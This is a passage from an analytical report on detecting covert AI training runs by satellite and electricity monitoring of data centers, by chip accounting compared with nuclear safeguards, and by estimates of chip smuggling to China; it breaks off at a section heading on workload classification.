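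Cloud cover matters most for short projects. Suppose that a satellite passes every 16 days and that clouds hide the site on 70% of passes (an invented figure). A 29-day run includes at most two passes, so the chance of at least one clear image is at most 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Over 18 months of construction there are 34 passes, and at least one clear image is almost certain. These figures treat the passes as independent, which understates the chance of several cloudy passes in a row in a region with a long rainy season.

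### Electricity records

Some electricity records exist before a data center operates. Developers apply for grid connections, and Epoch uses load announcements by grid operators as one of its sources. Air-quality permits for diesel backup generators can state how many a site will have and the capacity of each. Backup capacity is a rough guide to a site's peak power, although Epoch warns that it is sometimes much lower than the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

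Substations also give a clue to capacity. At Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists found a third in satellite images, about as large as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That matched the utility's announcement that xAI had requested another 150 MW. The inference relied on the published capacity of a similar substation on the same site.

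A data center that generates its own power may leave less evidence in grid records, but its generators are visible. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines.

The most direct evidence of a data center is its electrical load. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern to look for as high, continuous consumption that varies little between day and night. This pattern is easier to detect in more detailed data. For example, 100,000 H100 chips draw 130 MW, which is 1.2% of New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Ordinary changes in demand could easily mask that load in a citywide total, but it would be obvious in the records of a single substation.

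Koopmanschap and Barten list energy monitoring as a method that requires utilities' cooperation, because utilities hold the detailed records. Wasil and colleagues list it as one that a state can use without the consent of the country it suspects. Both may be right about different data. A foreign government could estimate electricity demand from published totals or intelligence, but it might not match the sensitivity that a utility would achieve with its own meters.

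A data center's average power consumption understates its capacity. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers use on average 60% to 80% of the power they are built for, so a site with 130 MW of capacity might average 78 to 104 MW. Analysts who treated that average as the site's capacity would underestimate the number of chips.

### Epoch AI's map of large data centers

Epoch AI has done the most detailed public work on measuring AI data centers from outside. Its database launched in November 2025 with 13 large sites, all in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025), and now covers many more, including some abroad.

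The researchers find most data centers by first looking through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases, then using images to find or confirm the exact site. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and matched the new buildings to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio.

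Once they have a location, they count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these features into a cooling capacity for each unit. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computers and their network equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

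One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. That is within 1% of the figure of about 212 MW derived from the water flow in the towers' permit.

Estimating the computers' power from the cooling adds more uncertainty, because even a correct figure for cooling may not give an accurate one for the computers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building there at 79 MW, less than 40% of that cooling capacity. The difference may be spare cooling.

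Epoch describes the error of its model in several ways:

- In principle, the true cooling capacity could be up to twice or as little as half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.
- In the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect.
- Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of it.
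- Overall, Epoch estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

The 77% to 118% range probably overstates how accurate the model would be on new sites, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data. The factor of 1.4 is a better guide, and it means that a site estimated at 119 MW probably has between 85 and 167 MW. Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

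The Federation of American Scientists cites a range of about 200 to 500 MW from Epoch's calculations for Colossus, which had a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation's author had worked on Epoch's project, so this does not independently confirm Epoch's method.

Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. It often has to infer the chip type from the owner's purchases and the date the building opened. Monitors might know neither for an undeclared site, and the same power can support very different amounts of computation depending on the hardware.

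### What the mapped share means

At launch, the 13 mapped sites held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100e, which Epoch gave as about 15%. Some reports wrongly give this as the share still hidden, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it correctly. Koopmanschap and Barten pair the same 15% with a later total of 20.2 million chips, although the percentage describes the map in November 2025.

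By 16 September 2026, the map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share on the map has roughly tripled in 13 months. Most of this increase came from adding sites and expanding the search abroad, so it reflects Epoch's work more than how easy data centers are to find.

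Epoch also leaves out some sites on purpose, giving priority to the largest and mostly excluding those that opened before 2024. It warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. Only three of the 86 sites were in China, which Globaïa attributes to the limits of open sources.

Unlike Epoch, a government looking for covert sites might have its own satellites, intelligence reports and legal access to utility records. But a covert site would not have the announcements and news stories that begin most of Epoch's searches, and it might not have permits either. The net effect of these differences is unknown, so 46% cannot serve even as a rough estimate of a government's coverage.

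### Searching a whole country

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical imagery is poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because it is costly, recent images are hard to get, and the buildings can look too generic to identify. Researchers who catalog data centers tend to use images only to check locations they already have. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), for instance, started with listed addresses and used images to confirm that each fell on a plausible building.

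The Federation gives commercial prices for satellite images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the area, resolution and provider. For a country of 500,000 square kilometers, about the size of Spain, one complete set of images would cost $7.5 million at $15 per square kilometer and $150 million at $300. Each SatVu thermal image covers 16 square kilometers, so one thermal survey of the same country would take more than 31,000 images.

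Searching in two stages would be much cheaper. Analysts could use free Sentinel-2 images to list all large new construction sites, then buy sharp images of only those. If there were 2,000 such sites (an invented count) and each image cost $1,000 (a price within the Federation's range), the second stage would cost $2 million. Because this search covers only new construction, it would miss nearly all data centers in existing buildings.

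People would also need software to look through so many images. The Federation calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual", but at least one classifier exists, written by Joshua Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW detection limit from it. It missed all four sites below that limit, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to establish a detection range. If the classifier actually detected 53% of sites below 10 MW, it would still miss all four about 5% of the time. The largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, so the results provide little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit is based on a single analysis, and they give no false-alarm rate for the classifier.

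Results for other kinds of facility are encouraging, but the tasks were easier. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) tested software for finding fracking wells. With high-resolution images, its recall (another name for sensitivity) was 94% and its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was 90%. With Sentinel-2 images, recall was still 88%.

Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, tested how well software could sort 800 images of industrial sites in the United States, India and China into six types, such as oil refineries and steelworks. The types did not include data centers. The software's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80% with an openly available AI model and 96% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gap suggests that better general-purpose models could quickly make software better at recognizing data centers too.

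However, every image in that test showed one of the six types of facility, while nearly every image in a national search would show none of them. Mondal and colleagues used images covering about 4 square kilometers each, so covering the country in the cost example would take 125,000 images. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,250 false alarms in a single pass.

High precision in a test can also be misleading. If a data-center classifier matched the fracking software's recall of 94% and precision of 90% on a test set in which half of the images showed a data center, its false-alarm rate would be about 10%. If it then examined 5,000 candidate buildings, five of them covert data centers, it would flag on average 4.7 of the covert data centers and about 522 other buildings, so its precision would be below 1%. A published precision is therefore useful for estimating coverage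 only if it comes with the false-alarm rate or the composition of the test set.

### Buildings that resemble AI data centers

Most alarms in a national search would come from buildings that resemble AI data centers in their cooling or power use. Ordinary data centers are the hardest to rule out. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) lists 9,946 data centers of all kinds, compiled from public sources. Its researchers could confirm 181 of 451 observations that might point to AI use. They left the other sites unresolved, since a lack of public evidence doesn't show that a building contains no AI chips. Monitors would face the same uncertainty even at known data centers.

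Cryptocurrency mines also closely resemble AI data centers. Both consist of computers that run day and night, and SatVu's example of a data center in a thermal image is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines with a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. The 96 AI data centers in one version of Epoch's directory average 157 MW of IT power, so the two groups overlap in size.

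Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power. A warehouse may have a roof and footprint similar to a data center's, but the trucks and loading bays along its sides usually distinguish it in images.

Cooling equipment helps to distinguish a large data center from other commercial buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of them beside a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten write that such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW data center typically has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

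Good records of legitimate sites may matter as much as better sensors. Suppose a country has 400 legitimate sites that draw steady loads above 10 MW, two covert data centers that do the same, and inspectors who can visit 20 sites a year. An electricity search flags all 402. If business records explain 95% of the legitimate sites, 22 sites remain and the inspectors can visit 91% of them, which is the effective coverage for the year. With the same electricity data but records that explain only 80%, 82 sites remain and effective coverage falls to 24%.

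Illegal cryptocurrency mining could provide a real-world test of electricity monitoring, because its operators also run computers around the clock and may hide them. The test would require an estimate of how many mines police and utilities missed, as well as a count of those they found. The comparison is weakest where miners steal their electricity. A utility can detect theft by comparing the power it supplies with the power it bills for, but this would not reveal a covert data center that paid its bills.

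### Less power for the same computation

Optical, thermal and electrical signals all depend mainly on how much power a site uses, whereas registration thresholds are based on computation. The relation between power and computation is changing quickly as chips improve. Google's Omaha site is a convenient example because Epoch AI assigns the same 79 MW of IT power to each of its five buildings. The first three are operating, but construction of the other two had not begun by May 2026, so their figures are projections.

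| Building | Start of operation | H100e added | Power per H100e | Power for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 kW | 198 MW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 kW | 165 MW |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.7 kW | 71 MW |
| 4 | January 2028 | 304,000 | 0.26 kW | 26 MW |
| 5 | July 2028 | 401,000 | 0.20 kW | 20 MW |

The whole site now has an estimated 199,000 H100e and 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW per H100e. Epoch projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.4 kW per H100e. From the first building to the last, computation per watt rises tenfold in a little over four years. That is about 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.6-fold annual improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite.

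The Omaha figures depend on Google's own chips and on how Epoch compares them with an H100. Epoch compares peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and a run that needs more precise arithmetic might gain less from the newer chips. Other large sites currently fall in a similar range. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2, another xAI site in Memphis, uses about 0.85 kW per H100e, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses about 1.27 kW.

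The example cluster of 100,000 H100e needs 119 MW of IT power at Omaha's current average and would need 44 MW at the average projected for 2028. The invented sensor that detects half of all sites at 100 MW, with a steepness of k = 3, would have a 63% chance of detecting the cluster at 119 MW but only an 8% chance at 44 MW, for the same training run. With the hardware projected for Omaha's fifth building, the cluster would need only 20 MW, and the chance of detection would be below 1%.

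A covert developer may not have the newest chips. If the cluster used actual H100s, the same sensor would still detect it 69% of the time. Anyone estimating the coverage of satellite or electricity monitoring therefore has to assume which chips covert developers can obtain, as well as how many.

More efficient chips make data centers harder to detect with all three sensors, so more data centers would probably escape all three as hardware improved. Cloud cover also makes optical and thermal images more likely to miss the same sites, because it blocks both.

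The same trend affects the 10 MW limit that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Clymer's classifier. They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e, which would take 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. With the hardware projected for Omaha's fifth building, 10 MW would support about 51,000 H100e, and the run would take less than six days. To keep detecting clusters of 10,000 H100e, monitors would have to find sites of about 2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten say cooling towers don't make economic sense for a data center that small, so satellite images would lack the feature that best distinguishes it from ordinary commercial buildings.

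## Finding missing chips by comparing production with known locations

A cluster too small to stand out in satellite images or electricity records still needs AI chips, and very few factories can make them. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors in 2023. Chip accounting takes advantage of this concentration. Monitors start with the number of chips that factories have made, subtract those in known locations and those no longer in use, and investigate the remainder.

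### The remainder and its error

The calculation is

missing chips = made − located − lost or retired

Nobody knows any of these three numbers exactly. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the remainder (the typical size of its error, written σ) follows from

σ² = σ²(made) + σ²(located) + σ²(lost or retired)

Take an invented account of the world's AI chips:

| Item | Millions of H100e | Standard error |
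|---|---|---|
| Made | 21.4 | 0.32 |
| Located | 19.5 | 0.22 |
| Lost or retired | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Missing | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The best estimate is that 500,000 H100e are missing. But if no chips were missing at all, errors alone would still produce a remainder at least this large about 11% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the monitors can raise an alarm only when the remainder exceeds 1.645σ, or about 660,000 H100e. If the true gap is G,

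sensitivity = Φ(G/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the heat-sensor example. Sensitivity reaches 95% when G/σ = 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29, so the smallest gap that the account reliably detects is 3.29σ. Here σ is 400,000 H100e, or 2% of a world stock of 20 million, and the smallest detectable gap is about 1.3 million H100e.

This account can sometimes detect smaller gaps. It would detect a gap of 660,000 H100e half the time, but it has only an 8% chance of detecting a gap of 100,000 H100e, the size of the example cluster, which is barely above its false-alarm rate.

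| Standard error, as a share of 20 million H100e | Smallest detectable gap | Time for that many chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 million H100e | 21 hours |
| 2% | 1.3 million | 2 days |
| 0.5% | 330,000 | 9 days |
| 0.15% | 99,000 | 29 days |
| 0.015% | 9,900 | 10 months |

Whether an error of 0.15% is achievable depends on how the individual errors combine. Suppose that 1,000 data centers hold 20,000 H100e each and that inspectors miscount each one by 5%, or 1,000 H100e. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is off by about 1,000 × √1,000 = 32,000 H100e, or 0.16%. If the errors are all in the same direction, for example because every inspector uses the same wrong conversion from power to chips, the total is off by 1 million H100e, or 5%.

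Public estimates probably have errors much larger than 2%. Epoch AI estimates that its map covers 30% to 79% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval).

### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have used this calculation for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors compare what a plant's books say should be there with what is physically there, and call the difference material unaccounted for (MUF):

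MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

The agency judges missing material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) gives the detection goals. Inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, with a probability of 90% to 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. For low-enriched uranium, they have a year.

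*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group arrived at such goals. The agency's model text for safeguards agreements set "timely detection" as an aim without defining it, so the group had to set numbers for the quantity, the time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. A coverage figure for covert training runs requires the same four numbers.

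Large plants could not meet the goals. According to Lyman, the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect is 3.29 times the relative measurement error times the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied this formula to the planned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. With an error of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Monthly inventories with the same relative error would lower this to about 20 kg a month, still more than twice the goal. Lyman reports that the IAEA for a time used a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could achieve, but later dropped that goal.

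A discrepancy can also take years to explain. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Much of it was powder stuck inside the equipment, but instruments could measure that powder only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken 8 kg. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and the unexplained amount did not fall below 10 kg until more than two years after the discrepancy became public. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting department was the first to notice, eight months after the leak began.

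### How chips differ from plutonium

Inspectors can count chips individually. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a liquid or a powder, so they have to measure it, and measurement always involves some error. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, MUF should be zero where a plant handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other value is a problem to investigate. A complete register of serial numbers could therefore make chip accounting much more accurate than plutonium accounting. The 2% error in the example comes from poor records, and better records could reduce it.

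In other respects, chips are harder to account for than nuclear material. A nuclear plant's account starts from an inventory measured by the operator and checked by inspectors, and it covers one site with guarded exits. No one has taken such an inventory of the world's AI chips. Nuclear accounting had a similar weakness outside declared plants, and the IAEA widened its approach in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in several countries.

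Chips also have no natural equivalent of the significant quantity. The number of chips that matters depends on the purpose of the rules and on how long a developer will wait, because fewer chips can complete the same run in more time. If the rules aim to keep models below a certain level of capability, the number shrinks over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) cites an estimate that the computation needed falls to about a third each year. By that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

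Even a perfect account of chips would not reveal a covert training run if the developer used chips that are where the register places them, or rented chips from another country, because no chips would be missing. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes an investor's example of chips sitting legally in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen logs in. Plutonium accounting is different because a state has to remove plutonium from a civilian plant to make a bomb with it.

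### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China

The closest real-world test of chip accounting is estimating how many advanced AI chips have been smuggled into China since the United States began restricting their export there in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many had arrived by the end of 2025. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user, usually through a reseller, so the paper estimates the total separately from each of these two steps.

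For the supply end, they compiled allegations from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, which Epoch rounds to nearly 300,000. Two cases make up 89% of it:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million worth reached China, though Epoch reads other passages as implying at least half.
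- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of 50,000 chips is about 111,000 H100e.

The Megaspeed case is a small-scale example of chip accounting. As usual with this method, a gap does not show where the chips went, so Epoch's model allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips having gone to China.

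The model then discounts the allegations on the list, assuming that about 80% of reported diversion is accurate (90% range 61% to 94%), with further discounts for individual cases. It also scales the result up to account for unreported smuggling, assuming that about 25% of smuggling comes to light. Epoch based this detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The rate is very uncertain. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, and a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

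The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. The model assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth to the total for chips that users obtained without a vendor.

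Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input. Epoch averaged their results, giving more weight to the supply side. The last two columns of this table divide the 282,000 H100e in the allegations by each estimate:

| Estimate | Median, H100e | 90% range | Alleged share at the median | Alleged share across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
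| Supply | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 53% | 18% to over 100% |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 40% | 12% to over 100% |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 43% | 18% to 97% |

A share above 100% is possible because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two separate ranges, partly because averaging two uncertain numbers lets their errors cancel. The narrower range is justified only if those errors are independent. Epoch notes that the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets rely on what journalists found, so the true range may be wider.

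### The share that came to light

Epoch's rounded figure of nearly 300,000 implies a detected share of about 45% at the median, and from under 20% to nearly all across the 90% range. Among published figures, this is the closest to a measured coverage, because it involves real smugglers with strong reasons to hide, some of whom journalists and prosecutors found. No comparable figure exists for covert training runs.

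But dividing the allegations by the supply estimate mostly gives back the assumed 25% detection rate used to produce that estimate. The result is above 25% mainly because the division uses the full list of allegations, while the model discounts them first. The resale estimate doesn't use the assumed rate, so its 40% figure is better evidence. If only 80% of the allegations are accurate, that figure falls to about 32%.

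Even if measured perfectly, the share of smuggled chips detected could be quite different from the share of training runs detected. Two cases account for most of the chips allegedly smuggled, so many small shipments could go unnoticed without changing the percentage much. Epoch also points out that catching one repeat smuggler can expose years of earlier deals. This raises the share of chips detected, but the same effect may not apply to training runs.

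The detections also came late. The $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025, and prosecutors filed charges in March 2026. At the average value in the case, those servers would contain about 29,000 H100e. In ten months at 40% utilization, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the example run, before the public learned of them. Officials knew earlier, since the Commerce Department had put shipments to the buyer on hold well before the indictment. If chips had to be detected within one month, the detected share would be far below 45%.

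Epoch's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is a large omission when studying training. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips alone make up about a third.

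### Earlier and later estimates

Estimates of the smuggling have risen over time. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, judged the volume relatively low but expected it to grow. Grunewald and Fist later estimated for CNAS that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates do not independently confirm Epoch's figure, because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch also drew on it for its resale model.

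Some of the apparent disagreement comes from using different units. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 H100e corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, since many are newer models than the H100. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a similar estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025.

A later estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis is higher. The firm does chip accounting by modeling how many AI chips manufacturers produce and where they go. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*, SemiAnalysis concluded in November 2026 that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by assuming that the power figure covers only the chips. If it also covers servers and cooling, 1.5 GW would support only about 1.25 million H100s, at about 1.2 kW each (the rate implied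 by Scher and Thiergart's figure for a 5,000-chip site). The estimate is difficult to compare with Epoch's because SemiAnalysis has not disclosed the number of chips and Epoch's estimate stops almost a year earlier.

Nvidia has given a much lower figure than Epoch's median, which would be about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson puts diversion at less than 0.5%, citing "recent court cases". Court cases include only detected and prosecuted smuggling, so this percentage cannot measure the total. The Straits Times reported that on 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

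### Tracking chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors should concentrate on tracking chips and use searches for secret data centers as a supplement. Their first reason is that a developer may not need a large building. Advances in distributed training, in which separate clusters train one model together, could let 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one site with 100,000. A site of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, a government could afford it. A satellite search would then have to find 20 small sites, while a comparison of chips produced with chips at known locations would still show 100,000 missing.

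They also point out that rules on AI mainly concern chips. More than 80% of data center power goes to computing other than AI, and some data centers run classified government networks that no state would want to open to foreign inspectors. Fewer than 20 plants can make the chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

The error formula supports only part of this case. To detect those 100,000 missing chips reliably, an account of 20 million H100e needs an error of no more than about 0.15%. An account built from outside estimates might be worse than a satellite search, which Scher and Thiergart think could be effective for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. Their preference for tracking chips makes sense if governments have a register and inspectors who can check it.

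Chips made before the register opens are the most serious obstacle. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of AI chips already exist and say they know of no central record of these chips. Registering new production does not locate them. Suppose that 20 million H100e exist when the register opens and that owners fail to declare 5% of them. After factories add another 20 million registered H100e, the undeclared share falls to 2.5%, but 1 million H100e are still missing. They remain usable until they fail or become too inefficient to be worth running.

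Chip accounting would also miss any AI chips made in secret. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring the machines that print the finest circuits could prevent secret production for years, but they worry that very capable AI systems might help someone find another way to make chips. Deciding which chips to count is also difficult, since a count limited to data-center chips would miss any training on pooled gaming processors.

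Records can also be wrong about who has the chips. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei, which is under US sanctions, obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If the allegations are true, TSMC's production total would have been correct, but its customer list would have shown the wrong owners for those chips.

Public records alone reveal little. The nonprofit C4ADS searched trade and procurement data for restricted chips going to China, counting only records that explicitly named the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives totals for two of the three routes examined, purchases by research institutions and shipments through other Asian countries. Together they come to about $22 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro indictment.

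### What inspections would add

With a register of serial numbers, inspectors could check a random sample of chips and would not have to count them all. If a share f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This holds for a site with 10,000 chips and for a world register of 20 million, where 1% would be 200,000 chips. Comparing production with known locations, with a 2% error, would detect a 1% gap only about 13% of the time.

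Clerical errors make this harder. If 0.5% of the entries are wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 300 will include at least one such error 78% of the time, so a single missing chip no longer indicates wrongdoing. Inspectors would instead have to check whether the error rate was higher than usual. To distinguish a rate of 0.5% from 1.5% with 95% sensitivity and 5% false alarms, they would need a sample of roughly 1,000. That is still a tiny fraction of the chips, but inspectors would need access to every site on the register, and sampling would not detect chips that owners never registered.

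Someone could also move chips between inspections, so Scher and Thiergart suggest adding cameras and perimeter controls, which arms-control inspectors already use for nuclear weapons. They consider a register feasible within a year and expect politics to be the main obstacle.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

Chips could also help verify their own location. A server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply could come from a chip that is nearby or far away.

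The method depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer for the chip from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable governments, and that developing better ones would take at least two years. A separate secure processor, added to existing chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure, might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Current technology may be good enough against ordinary smugglers. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s.

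Remote checks would give monitors a list of located chips instead of an estimate. Some chips would fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as a fault or a lost connection. Suppose 1% of 20 million H100e, or 200,000, fail to respond for these reasons, and monitors can predict that number to within 10%. The standard error is then 20,000 H100e, and the smallest detectable gap is about 66,000, compared with 1.3 million for the invented account. These figures assume that the checks cover every chip.

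### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would make some form of location checking compulsory for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips, and lets the department choose the mechanism, such as remote location checks or periodic audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the text does not require audits to be random or unannounced. This matters for accuracy because an audit that the owner expects may produce a complete count only for that day.

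The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements for remote checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do such checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

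By early November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to keep the act in the final text. Congress still had to pass the bill, so the act was not yet law.

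The act is meant to catch smugglers, and it would cover only some of the chips in a worldwide count. The requirement in the March version applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, chips already abroad that never change hands, or chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. For covered chips, the checks would show where a chip is but not whether it is training a model.

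## Recognizing undeclared training inside known data centers

When a covert run uses registered chips at their listed location, monitors have to work out what those chips are doing. Workload classification means inferring this from measurements such as power use, without reading the model or its data. Researchers have tested it on real chips, so its error rates are better documented than those of satellite searches or chip accounting. But the tests were small and used no falsified readings.

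### How training differs from other computing

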